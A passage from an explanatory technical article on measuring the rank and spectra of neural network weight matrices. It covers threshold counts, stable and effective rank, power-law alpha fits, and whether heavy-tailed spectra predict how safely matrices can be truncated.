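| 50% | 0.175 | 3,188 | 214 | LRC |
| 70% | 0.260 | 2,755 | 1 | LRC |

Without the spike, r falls gradually and the matrix is always an N-LRC, but with it, r falls from 2,432 to 1 over the same range of targets. Rank counts based on a cut-off can be similarly unstable in real models. *CAST* (2025), a study of how transformer layers transform their inputs, counts the singular values above a cut-off in GPT-2. The count for layer 3 was 64 with a cut-off of 10⁻¹ and 507 with one of 10⁻⁸, while the counts for the earliest layers hardly changed.

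Large isolated singular values, as in the example, do occur during training. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examines the momentum matrices of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which are running averages of its gradients. In every type of layer, one singular value dominated the spectrum and was often at least ten times larger than the others. These are not weight matrices, so they don't show how often the threshold test goes wrong.

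The test drops only singular values less than k times the largest, so with k = 0.175, truncation changes the output for a unit-length input by at most 17.5% of the largest singular value. But thousands of small values can add up, so a square matrix that keeps 400 of 4,096 values at this threshold could lose anywhere from nothing to about 90% of its squared norm. The loss is greatest when one value is large and all the others are close to the threshold. The rank counts reported for LLaMA-2's query matrices therefore aren't enough to determine how much truncation would remove.

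Whether losing the noise harms the network is a separate question, which only a functional test can settle.

### Other measures on the same matrix

The table gives other measures for the same two matrices. "Effective rank" is the entropy-based measure, computed from either the singular values or their squares.

| Measure | Noise alone | Noise and spike |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, k = 0.175 | 3,188 | 214 |
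| 90% energy rank | 2,088 | 2,073 |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 42 |
| Effective rank | 3,297 | 3,285 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 2,484 | 2,307 |
| Values above the noise edge | 0 | 1 |

Like the threshold test, stable rank is misleading here because it divides by the largest singular value. It equals the reciprocal of that value's share of the squared norm. The spike accounts for 2.4% of the squared norm, so the stable rank is about 42 regardless of how the other 97.6% is distributed.

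*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) uses stable rank and effective rank together to identify networks whose representations have collapsed onto one direction. A representation counts as collapsed if its stable rank is at most 1.05, so that one direction holds at least 95% of the energy, and its effective rank is at most 1.5. Using both measures also helps with weight matrices. In the example, the spike cuts the stable rank by 96% but the effective rank by less than 1%, which suggests that only the largest singular value changed.

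The energy rank hardly changes because the spike adds little energy. At the 90% level, it stays just above half the full rank, so the matrix remains an N-LRC. The weakness of energy rank is that the classification depends on the chosen percentage. A pure noise matrix holds 80% of its energy in only 39% of its full rank, so an analyst who used an 80% level with the half-rank rule would call random matrices low-rank.

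The energy rank also fails when the spike is large enough. If the spike were 192 or more, it would hold 90% of the energy by itself and the energy rank would be 1. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses a stricter level of 99% to follow the attention matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps, and finds no sign of collapse to a single direction. At that level, the spike would have to reach about 640 to reduce the energy rank to 1. The paper calls this energy measure "effective rank", but its values are not comparable with those of the entropy-based effective rank.

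Energy is a particularly poor guide for dividing a fixed total rank among a model's layers. *Swift-SVD* (2026) reports that the largest singular values for the key and value modules of Llama-7B reach 10⁵, far above the median. Methods that only minimise the total squared error then favour layers with large singular values and often give the others too little rank. The threshold test has an advantage here because it normalises each matrix, which removes this difference in scale.

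Effective rank is least affected by the spike, but it can err in the opposite direction and come out too high. In a matrix with 100 singular values of 1 and 3,996 of 0.02, the first 100 hold 98.4% of the squared norm, and the threshold test correctly gives r = 100. The effective rank is about 1,020, because the small values make up 44% of the unsquared total. Squaring the values first reduces this effect, but the two versions are easy to confuse. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of representations in video and multimodal models, uses both and calls the unsquared one RankMe.

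Counting the singular values above the noise edge measures how many learned directions are detectable. The edge is at 2 and only the spike exceeds it, so this matrix has one. But truncating to rank 1 would discard 97.6% of the squared norm, even more than the threshold test discards. The count is therefore a suitable truncation rank only if the bulk does nothing useful.

The noise edge can be estimated without using the largest value at all. Gavish and Donoho's rule sets the cut-off at a multiple of the median singular value. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses it to choose ranks for matrices of training history, with the multiple

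ω(β) = 0.56β³ − 0.95β² + 1.82β + 1.43

where β is the shorter dimension divided by the longer. For a square matrix, ω is 2.86. The median in the example is 0.81, so the cut-off is 2.31 and only the spike survives. Making the spike ten times larger would leave the cut-off practically unchanged, whereas the cut-off of the threshold test would also become ten times larger.

Nishikawa and colleagues warn of a related weakness in their score for comparing such thresholds. The score can fall even though the network stays accurate when only the first few signal values are large and the rest lie near the bulk. A matrix with a few strong spikes and many weak learned directions is therefore hard to judge from its spectrum with either method.

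Two quick checks catch the false positive. The first is to divide the sum of the squares of the values below k by the sum of all the squares, which gives the discarded share, 80% in the example. The second is to remove the largest value, or the few that stand clearly above the rest, and normalise again. Removing the spike raises r from 214 to about 3,188, while a matrix with several hundred strong directions would keep a similar rank.

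## Fitting a power law to the eigenvalue density

The threshold test counts the singular values close to the largest one. A power-law fit uses only the upper end of the eigenvalue density and measures how quickly the density falls there. Martin and Mahoney use the resulting exponent, alpha, to judge how far training has moved a matrix from its random starting point, but alpha doesn't give a truncation rank.

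### Six phases of training

Regularization is anything that keeps a network from merely memorizing its training data. Developers usually add it on purpose, for example as a penalty on large weights. According to the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, training also regularizes a network without such additions, and the effect is visible in the spectrum. The theory treats a trained matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. As the signal grows, the eigenvalue density passes through five phases, and a sixth follows if regularization goes too far.

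| Phase | Eigenvalue density |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Matches the Marchenko–Pastur distribution |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues reach just past the upper edge of the bulk |
| Bulk+spikes | Several large eigenvalues stand clearly apart from an intact bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk loses its sharp edge and trails off towards larger values |
| Heavy-tailed | A power-law tail replaces the edge, with no gap between signal and noise |
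| Rank collapse | One or a few huge eigenvalues dominate and most of the others vanish |

Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large model they examined, while small or old networks such as LeNet5 reached only the bulk+spikes phase. They also reproduced the phases in MiniAlexNet, a reduced version of AlexNet. As they lowered the batch size (the number of training examples used for each weight update) from 500 to 2, its fully connected layers changed smoothly from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Rank collapse occurred only when they added an extreme penalty on the size of the weights.

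The experiment shows that one training setting can make both the tail heavier and the network more accurate. It doesn't show that the heavier tail causes the higher accuracy, or that a given alpha means the same thing in another network.

### Estimating alpha

The standard procedure comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), and a Python package called powerlaw implements most of it. The analyst starts with the squared singular values and does the following:

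1. Pick a candidate starting point for the tail, λ_min, and keep the n eigenvalues at or above it.
2. Estimate alpha from those n eigenvalues by maximum likelihood.
3. Measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution of the tail and the fitted one.
4. Repeat for other starting points and keep the one with the smallest distance.
5. Draw many artificial samples from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and record how often its distance is at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value, and a small one counts against the power law.
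6. Compare the fit with rival distributions.

The maximum-likelihood step has a simple solution. A power law that starts at λ_min has the density

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^−α

The logarithm of the likelihood of n independent values is n·ln(α − 1) − α·Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), plus a term without alpha. Setting its derivative to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

and the curvature at that point gives a standard error of (α − 1)/√n.

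For the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, with the tail starting at 1, the logarithms are 0.182, 0.405, 0.693, 1.099 and 1.792, which sum to 4.171. Alpha is therefore 1 + 5/4.171 = 2.20, with a standard error of 1.20/√5 = 0.54. The largest eigenvalue accounts for 43% of the sum. Without it, alpha rises to 2.68 and the standard error to 0.84.

The starting point matters as much as the largest value, as the table shows for the same five eigenvalues.

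| Start of tail | Eigenvalues used | Alpha | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.99 | 1.15 |

The estimate is also biased upwards in small samples. With a fixed start, the estimate of α − 1 is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average. Correcting for this in the first row lowers α from 2.20 to 1.96, which would move the layer from "well trained" to "overfitted" on the usual scale.

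Real matrices have more eigenvalues in the tail. With 400, the bias is negligible and the standard error is 0.10 at an alpha of 3. This standard error leaves out the uncertainty from choosing where the tail starts. The formula also treats the eigenvalues as independent draws, but Thamm and colleagues found that neighbouring singular values of trained matrices repel each other, as they do in random matrices. Repulsion spaces the values more evenly than independent draws, so the formula probably overstates the sampling error.

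Fitting the singular values instead of the eigenvalues gives a different exponent for the same matrix. A density that falls as λ^−α in the eigenvalues falls as σ^−(2α−1) in the singular values, so the example would give 3.40 instead of 2.20. Reading the exponent directly from the slope of a cumulative plot also gives the wrong value, because that slope is α − 1 instead of α.

### The usual reading and its evidence

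Researchers usually take an alpha between 2 and 4 to mean that a layer is well trained, a lower alpha to suggest overfitting or rank collapse, and a higher one to suggest under-training. An elongated weight matrix can also raise alpha, so these limits do not apply equally well to all layers.

The range reflects what researchers found in released models. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, report that nearly all fitted exponents in networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet lie between 2 and 5. They also cite an earlier survey of nearly 7,500 weight matrices and feature maps, in which almost every pretrained architecture had heavy tails. Because developers mostly release models that work, such surveys can't establish how often a poor model has the same alpha.

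The main test in the 2019 paper covers more than 50 image classifiers from 15 architectures, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Martin and Mahoney compared each model's published test accuracy with a weighted sum over its layers:

α̂ = (1/L) · Σ αₗ · log₁₀ λₗ,max

Here L is the number of layers and λₗ,max is the largest eigenvalue of layer l. They found that α̂ tracked accuracy very well within many series of related models, such as VGG11 to VGG19. Computing α̂ requires no training or test data.

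This is weaker evidence for alpha than it seems, because α̂ also depends on the scale of the weights. Two layers that both have an alpha of 3 contribute 3 and 6 to the sum if their largest eigenvalues are 10 and 100. Martin and Mahoney argue that α·log λ_max is approximately the logarithm of the matrix's squared norm, and the average log norm also correlated well with accuracy, though α̂ did better. Scaling one ReLU layer up by a factor of 10 and the next down by the same factor leaves every output unchanged but changes the sum by twice the difference between their alphas.

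Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) followed with a broader study of pretrained models. They averaged four quantities over the layers: the squared norm and the largest eigenvalue, which don't involve alpha, and α·log λ_max and the sum of the eigenvalues raised to the power alpha, which do. According to Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, these strongly predicted the quality of vision models when the models compared were from the same group. Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to language models, where Wilson and colleagues again describe measures of the tail as surprisingly strong predictors. They have since linked the tail to a free energy computed from the final layer's weights.

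*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) tests whether the spectra of a model's weights can predict how successfully an attacker can work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Such attacks are easier if the model has memorised its examples. The study trained fully connected networks with 11 combinations of depth and width on an image dataset and a table of numerical features, and attacked them using 64 imitation models. Stable rank had a strong positive correlation with the attack's overall success. The log alpha-norm, which combines alpha with scale, had a consistent negative correlation with success when the attacker was allowed very few false alarms. Both measures correlated with attack success more strongly than the gap between training and test performance did. Because the main findings concern stable rank and a measure that mixes alpha with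 scale, they give little support to particular cut-offs for alpha.

Random matrices are another problem for the cut-offs, since some of the untrained layers that Mason-Williams and colleagues generated had an alpha between 2 and 6. A change in alpha within a series of similar models is a useful clue about training, much more so than a single value between 2 and 4.

### Why 2 is the boundary

The boundary is at 2 because a power-law density has a finite mean only if alpha is above 2. At or below 2, the mean keeps growing as larger eigenvalues become possible, so a few eigenvalues can account for most of the sum of all eigenvalues.

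Heavy-tailed random matrices have a corresponding boundary at an alpha of 2, where the variance of their entries becomes infinite. Suppose a matrix has independent entries w whose density falls as |w|^−(1+μ). When the tail is very heavy, the largest eigenvalues are close to the squares of the largest entries, up to a common scale factor. Substituting λ = w² gives a density that falls as λ^−(1+μ/2), so alpha is 1 + μ/2 and equals 2 when μ = 2. Martin and Mahoney divide "moderately" from "very" heavy-tailed matrices at the same μ.

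In *SETOL* (2025), Martin and Hinrichs argue that learning is ideal at this boundary of 2, so a layer at 3.5 is only adequate and a layer at 1.8 has overshot. Previously, 2 was treated as the lower end of an acceptable range, and layers at 2.1 and 3.5 both counted as well trained. Their argument draws on the statistical mechanics of learning, and Wilson and colleagues describe derivations of this kind as heuristic.

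The target also requires a more precise estimate of alpha than the range did. At an alpha of 2, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 400 tail eigenvalues, and changing where the tail starts can easily shift the estimate by more than 0.05.

### Tests that reject the power law

The fitting formula returns an alpha for any list of positive numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Thamm and colleagues therefore tested the fit on eight layers. They used 2,500 synthetic samples per p-value and rejected the power law if p was below 0.05. They also rejected it if a truncated power law, λ^−α·e^−βλ, in which an exponential factor cuts off the largest values, fit clearly better. To compare the two, they summed the differences between their log-densities over the tail and checked whether the total was larger than chance would explain.

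| Layer | Alpha | p-value | Truncated law clearly better | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, second dense | 2.51 | 0.0019 | Yes | Rejected |
| MiniAlexNet, second convolutional | 2.14 | 0.9628 | No | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first dense | 2.29 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense | 2.25 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense | 3.02 | 0.9990 | No | Not rejected |
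| VGG19, first dense | 2.27 | 0.0011 | No | Rejected |
| VGG19, second dense | 2.19 | 0.0007 | No | Rejected |
| VGG19, third dense | 2.07 | 0.0590 | Yes | Rejected |

Only two of the eight spectra passed. They have 300 and 1,000 eigenvalues, whereas four of the six that failed have 4,096. Deviations from a power law are harder to detect in a smaller sample, so the two passes are weak evidence for a true power law.

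All eight alphas nevertheless lie between 2.07 and 3.02, within the range for good training. The perceptron's second layer has an alpha of 2.51, even though the network had memorised its training images, with 100% accuracy on them and 55.4% on test images. An alpha in this range therefore didn't rule out a large gap between training and test accuracy. The network may still have been about as well trained as its design allowed, because its test accuracy was similar to that of the study's other perceptrons on the same data.

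The Hill estimator leads to the same conclusion. It averages the local slope of the cumulative distribution over a window of 20 eigenvalues and moves the window along the tail. If the tail follows a power law, the averaged slope stays constant. In the third dense layer of VGG19, the slope corresponds to an alpha of about 2 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 3 for the largest, so no single exponent describes the tail. Thamm and colleagues conclude that alpha is a heuristic for describing spectra and not a genuine property of their tails.

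Nishikawa and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on an AlexNet they had trained on CIFAR-10 and rejected the power law in every fully connected layer. This result challenges the theory less than the earlier one did. They trained for 30 epochs with a batch size of 128, and Martin and Mahoney's own experiments link larger batches to lighter tails. In the first two fully connected layers, which have 1,024 and 4,096 singular values, only 10 values per layer exceeded the noise edge. Those spectra look like the bulk+spikes phase, for which the theory predicts no power-law tail.

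### Truncation and finite size

Defenders of the theory can reply that it never required an unlimited power law. Martin and Mahoney described the tails from the start as heavy but with finite support, meaning that they end at some largest value. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, add that log-normal and truncated distributions can be impossible to distinguish from power laws in practice. They cite Yang and colleagues' finding that truncated power laws can describe weight spectra more informatively.

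Truncation would explain the changing slope in VGG19. On logarithmic axes, the density λ^−α·e^−βλ has a local slope of −(α + βλ), which steepens as λ grows. With α = 2 and β = 0.1, the apparent exponent is 2.1 at λ = 1 and 3 at λ = 10. A pure power law fitted to such a tail gives an alpha that is too high and depends on where the fit starts. Alphas from pure and truncated fits are therefore not comparable, so analysts should report which they used.

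However, the truncated law was clearly better in only two of the six rejected cases. For the first two dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19, the comparison was inconclusive even though the pure power law failed badly. These spectra may follow neither law, since the comparison only ranks the two laws and doesn't test whether either fits.

A small sample alone can't explain a low p-value, because the synthetic samples used to compute it are just as small. Finite size can explain it only if the limited dimensions of a matrix change the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, which does happen in heavy-tailed random matrices. Martin and Mahoney expect moderately heavy-tailed matrices of ordinary size to behave like very heavy-tailed ones, and they found that the relation between alpha and the norm levels off for large μ. This makes deviations from an ideal power law plausible, but it also means that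 the fitted alpha depends partly on the size of the matrix.

### The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model

Heavy-tailed entries are one possible cause of spectra that are wide but often fail the test for a power law. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) showed in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* how training can create such entries. In a simple regression problem, each update multiplies the weights by a random factor and adds a random term. Even if the factor shrinks the weights on average, occasional runs of large factors can produce very large weights, and the weights then follow a power law. In trained networks, however, the eigenvalues have heavy tails but the individual entries do not.

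The training data are another possible cause, since many datasets have power-law spectra themselves. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that the data contribute, but argue that they can't be the only cause because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents.

Their own model, the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution, produces a wide spectrum from weaker repulsion between eigenvalues. A 2 × 2 symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b shows where repulsion comes from. The gap between its eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²). The eigenvalues coincide only if a equals c and b is zero, which rarely happen together, so small gaps are rare. Restricting the eigenvectors to the coordinate axes removes this repulsion. The matrix is then diagonal, so b is always zero, and small gaps become common because the eigenvalues coincide whenever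 a equals c.

For N eigenvalues, the model multiplies their joint probability by |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for every pair. An unstructured symmetric matrix has an exponent of 1, so κ equals N. Hodgkinson and colleagues estimated κ for matrices made of n × n blocks of size m × m, the layout of a matrix that compares n training examples across m outputs. With 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, their formulas give these values:

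| Structure | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Kronecker-like (eigenvectors built from two smaller sets) | about 100 |
| Separate symmetric blocks on the diagonal | about 9 |
| Diagonal | 0 |

When κ is very large, the eigenvalues repel each other strongly and are also strongly confined, which holds them close to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. When κ is small, both forces are weak and each eigenvalue moves almost independently, so the spectrum spreads out even without unusually large entries in the matrix. If the mean eigenvalue is 1 and γ is the matrix's shorter dimension divided by its longer one, the variance is γ(1 + 2/κ). The widening therefore adds 2γ/κ to the Marchenko–Pastur variance of γ.

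Hodgkinson and colleagues compared the model with the 1,000 × 3,072 weight matrix of MiniAlexNet's first fully connected layer after training with six batch sizes. The variances below come from the formula and exclude any spikes.

| Batch size | Phase | κ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 800 and 250 | Random-like, bleeding-out and bulk+spikes | Infinite | 0.33 |
| 100 | Bulk-decay | 5.5 | 0.44 |
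| 50 | Heavy-tailed | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Rank collapse | 0.001 | 651 |

One family of curves thus covers all the phases, with spikes added separately. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of batch size, because the learning rate was 2 divided by the batch size and rose from 0.002 to 0.4 as the batch size fell. The derivation for weights also assumes a final layer that solves a least-squares problem exactly, whereas the experiment measured an earlier layer.

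For large eigenvalues x, the model's density for a weight matrix behaves like

x^(κ/2γ + κ/2 − 1) · e^(−κx/2γ)

so it ends in an exponential cutoff. The power in front never falls faster than 1/x, which means that an alpha between 2 and 4 can't be the exponent in this formula. A power-law fit would instead pick up the slope in some stretch where the cutoff is already bending the curve. With κ = 1.9, the largest of 1,000 eigenvalues should lie at about five times the mean, compared with 2.5 times for the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The local exponent there is already above 10.

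The model produces a true power law for feature matrices, which describe a network's internal activations or how its outputs respond to changes in the weights. Their spectrum involves the reciprocals of these eigenvalues and has exponent 1 + κ/2γ − κ/2, or about 3 for κ = 1.9. For weight matrices, the model's "heavy-tailed" spectrum is much wider than a random matrix's, but its tail eventually falls off exponentially.

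The model explains how wide spectra can arise, but it doesn't yet justify the usual interpretation of alpha. Hodgkinson and colleagues say it is premature to link κ precisely to how well a network generalises. In their experiment, the network trained with a batch size of 5 had the smallest κ, but too much regularisation had impaired its ability to learn the task.

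## Checking whether a heavy tail means the matrix can be truncated

Neither alpha nor a threshold count measures how much truncation would degrade the network's performance. For an idealised spectrum, a short calculation converts both into retained energy, the share of the sum of squared singular values that truncation keeps. Only experiments can show whether the network needs the discarded part, and several have found that retained energy predicts this poorly.

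### From alpha to retained energy

Suppose that all n eigenvalues of a matrix follow a power law that starts at λ_min. Integrating the density from some value λ upwards gives the fraction of eigenvalues above λ:

q = (λ/λ_min)^−(α−1)

Weighting each eigenvalue by its size before integrating gives the fraction of the energy above λ, which is defined only if alpha is above 2:

E = (λ/λ_min)^−(α−2)

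Eliminating λ/λ_min from these equations gives the energy held by the top fraction q:

E = q^((α−2)/(α−1))

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula for wealth. If wealth follows a power law with an exponent alpha of 2.1, the richest 20% of people own about 86% of the total. Even a tiny group owns nearly everything as alpha approaches 2, while the richest 10% own little more than 10% when alpha is large.

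| Spectrum | Energy in the top 10% | Share of full rank needed for 90% of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha 2.2 | 68% | 53% |
| Power law, alpha 2.5 | 46% | 73% |
| Power law, alpha 3 | 32% | 81% |
| Power law, alpha 4 | 22% | 85% |
| Random square matrix | 31% | 51% |

All four alphas lie in the range that researchers usually associate with good training. But at an alpha of 3, the top 10% of singular values hold about as much energy as in a square matrix of pure noise, and at 4 they hold less. A matrix can therefore have a "well-trained" alpha without being low-rank by energy.

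The power laws look even worse in the last column because a pure power law has no eigenvalues near zero. Its smallest eigenvalue is λ_min, while a random square matrix has many tiny eigenvalues that can be dropped with almost no change to the matrix.

The formula also counts rare eigenvalues larger than any that a finite matrix is likely to have. At an alpha of 2.2, the formula gives 68% as the share of energy in the top 10% of eigenvalues, but the share is about 59% for 4,096 eigenvalues at their typical positions. When alpha is 3 or more, the difference is less than one percentage point.

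### From alpha to a threshold count

The threshold test keeps singular values that are at least k times the largest, so it keeps eigenvalues of at least k²λ_max. The largest of n eigenvalues typically lies where the power law predicts only one eigenvalue at or above it:

n · (λ_max/λ_min)^−(α−1) = 1

The number of eigenvalues above k²λ_max is then

r = n · (k²λ_max/λ_min)^−(α−1) = k^−2(α−1)

The matrix size cancels out, so the count depends only on k and alpha, up to a maximum of n. The table uses k = 0.175 and n = 4,096, with the eigenvalues at their typical positions.

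| Alpha | Singular values kept | Share of full rank | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 0.8% | 46% |
| 2.2 | 66 | 1.6% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 187 | 4.6% | 32% |
| 3 | 1,066 | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 100% | 100% |

At this threshold, every matrix with a pure power-law spectrum and an alpha below about 3.2 keeps less than half its rank and counts as a low-rank component. The two heavy-tail criteria would therefore often agree on such a matrix, but truncating it could still discard most of its energy. For example, at an alpha of 2.5, each of the 3,909 dropped values is less than 17.5% of the largest, but together they hold about two-thirds of the energy.

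The count also depends heavily on the largest eigenvalue. At an alpha of 2.5, the count falls from 187 to 66 if that eigenvalue is twice its typical size. If the eigenvalues were independent draws, the largest would be at least twice its typical size in about 30% of samples, although repulsion between eigenvalues probably makes real spectra vary less.

### Where real spectra differ

Few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out, and weight spectra usually have a bulk below λ_min. The energy formula then applies only within the tail. If the tail contains a fraction t of the eigenvalues and a fraction e of the energy, the top fraction q of the whole matrix holds

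E = e · (q/t)^((α−2)/(α−1))

as long as q is no larger than t. Suppose that 400 of 4,000 eigenvalues form a tail with an alpha of 2.5 and hold 60% of the energy. The top 40 then hold 46% of that 60%, or 28% of the total. A published alpha without t and e isn't enough for this calculation.

Spectra can also differ at the upper end, where an exponential cutoff shrinks the largest eigenvalues. As a result, there is less energy at the top and more values pass the threshold.

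An analyst also cannot infer alpha from the number of singular values above a threshold. The query matrices in which Jaiswal and colleagues found fewer than 400 values above 0.175 would have alphas below about 2.7 if their spectra were pure power laws. But the earlier example of noise with one large spike has 214 values above the threshold, about as many as an alpha of 2.5 would give, even though it has no power-law tail. If the singular values are available, it is better to add up the squares of those that truncation would drop.

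The spectra that Staats and colleagues measured show no sharp drop to near zero, and Liu and colleagues infer from this that pretrained weights are numerically close to full rank. This is a good reason not to assume that truncation would discard negligible energy. But numerical rank is a count of the singular values above a small noise level, so it doesn't show how much energy truncation would discard.

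### Why small singular values can matter

Energy measures damage to the weights, while the network's next layer receives the outputs. For an input x, dropping the i-th singular component changes the output by σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ. The u's are perpendicular, so the squared changes add up, and the average squared error in the output is

Σ σᵢ² · mean of (vᵢ·x)²

summed over the dropped components. This is proportional to the discarded energy only if the inputs are equally strong along every dropped direction. A component with a singular value of 0.2 contributes four times as much to the output as one with a singular value of 1 if the mean squared input along its direction is 100 times as large.

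Staats and colleagues found directions of this kind by comparing singular vectors with the main directions of the network's activations, the signals that pass between layers. In the up matrix of one block of BERT, an early language model, the largest and smallest singular values lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range. The singular vectors at both ends overlapped strongly with the activation directions, while those in between overlapped much less.

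They then tested whether the network used these directions. In a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, they divided each matrix's singular values into deciles. They set one decile to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

Removing the largest decile of singular values did substantial damage. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased steadily from the largest decile to the smallest. In the up and down matrices, however, removing the smallest decile did more harm than removing deciles from the middle. Truncation discards the smallest values first, so in these matrices it discards values that matter more than some of those it keeps.

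Shape accounts for part of the difference between matrix types. Pythia's up and down matrices are four times as long as they are wide. The smallest decile holds about 3.3% of the energy in a random matrix of that shape, compared with 0.08% in a random square matrix. But in both shapes the middle deciles hold more energy than the smallest one, so energy can't explain why removing the middle deciles did less harm.

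In the 2025 conference version of the study, Staats and colleagues add that removing singular values outside the random-matrix range raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. They also report that in a fine-tuned model, sometimes only two of the ten deciles matter more than the one with the smallest values.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiment used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Staats and colleagues removed one decile of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest decile before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five runs, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply.

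They conclude that fine-tuning stores important information in the small singular values, which would reconcile two earlier results. In *Language model compression with weighted low rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned their models before truncating them and found that small singular values were critical. Another team did no further fine-tuning and reported that removing small singular values could improve performance.

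A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing a decile only if the decile is removed beforehand. The Pythia experiment avoids this problem because it involved no training after the cut, and the smallest singular values in the up and down matrices already mattered there. Under either explanation, someone compressing a fine-tuned model can't assume that a truncation is harmless because it was harmless in the pretrained model.

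### Random-looking matrices can go either way

Jaiswal and colleagues write that matrices without a heavy tail in their sorted spectrum cannot be effectively factorised. Pythia's attention-output matrices are a counterexample to the idea that such matrices need most of their directions. In one of the middle blocks, their singular values stay within the Marchenko–Pastur range and their singular vectors show no notable overlap with the activations. Yet Staats and colleagues found that these matrices were the least sensitive overall to removing deciles of their singular values, and that only a few singular values had much effect.

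The experiment shows that a network may hardly use most of the directions in a matrix whose spectrum looks random. But the experiment removed only a tenth of the singular values at a time, so it doesn't establish how far an attention-output matrix could be truncated.

Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change. The normal network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values from three layers made almost no difference to the normal network but clearly hurt the lazy one.

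In a further test, they froze the first two layers of a network at their random initial values and trained only the later ones. They then removed singular values from the first two layers until 80% of the total was gone. Accuracy fell from 46% to random guessing, while the same removal in a fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers had learned to depend on the particular random matrices in front of them, so removing what looked like noise disrupted the network's computation.

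### Most of the energy, none of the accuracy

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* reports a much larger gap between energy and function. The study trained small transformers, with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, to add two numbers, multiply them, and sum their squares, all modulo 97. Each model learned the three tasks at once. Every trained model exceeded 97% accuracy on average, compared with about 1% for guessing.

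The test truncated every matrix in the shared part of the network to the same rank and left the embeddings and output layers unchanged. At rank 50, the matrices kept 88% of their energy, but accuracy was at chance. Keeping 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because a random square matrix of width 128, the width of the two smaller models, would keep about 80% at the same rank.

The results at rank 64 varied greatly with the strength of weight decay, shown here in the column headings.

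| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, width 128 | 67% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 3.5% |
| Medium, width 128 | 87% | 66% | 38% | 29% | 3.3% |
| Large, width 256 | 74% | 75% | 70% | 19% | 8.2% |

The distribution of energy across singular values was nearly the same in all 15 cases. According to the study, stronger weight decay moves essential information into the small singular values without changing the shape of the spectrum.

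Leftover initial noise could produce the same pattern, because the study truncated the change in the weights instead of the final weights. Stronger decay tends to make the learned weights smaller, so the leftover noise would obscure them more easily. Truncating the final weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

The study also found a low-dimensional description that did work. It recorded the whole network's weights throughout training and calculated the main directions in which they moved. Rebuilding the final weights from the top five directions gave 93–99% accuracy.

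A low-dimensional path through training is not evidence that the individual matrices are low-rank, because each direction specifies a change to every matrix at once, and that change can have full rank in each of them. A network that moves along one such direction has only one degree of freedom, even if none of its matrices can be truncated. Storing the directions doesn't save space, because each one has as many entries as the model has parameters. Five directions take five times the space of the model.

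### Low-rank activations and full-rank weights

A layer's outputs can occupy few dimensions even if its weight matrix has no low-rank structure. The singular values of an identity matrix are all equal, so they can't be used to choose which directions to keep. But if all its inputs lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, its outputs do too, and a rank-ten matrix can reproduce them exactly.

Similarly, Yu and Wu (2023) found in *Compressing Transformers* that layer outputs in DeiT-B, an image-classification transformer, needed a much smaller share of their dimensions than the weights did to hold 90% of the energy. They ran a standard set of 50,000 validation images through the model and examined two layers in each of its 12 blocks. Yu and Wu describe the weights as nearly full rank.

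Their compression method uses this difference. It collects a layer's outputs on a small sample, finds the k directions in which they vary most, and makes these the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces the weight matrix W with the factors U and UᵀW and adjusts the bias to preserve the average output. Ordinary truncation produces factors of the same size but chooses the directions from the weights alone.

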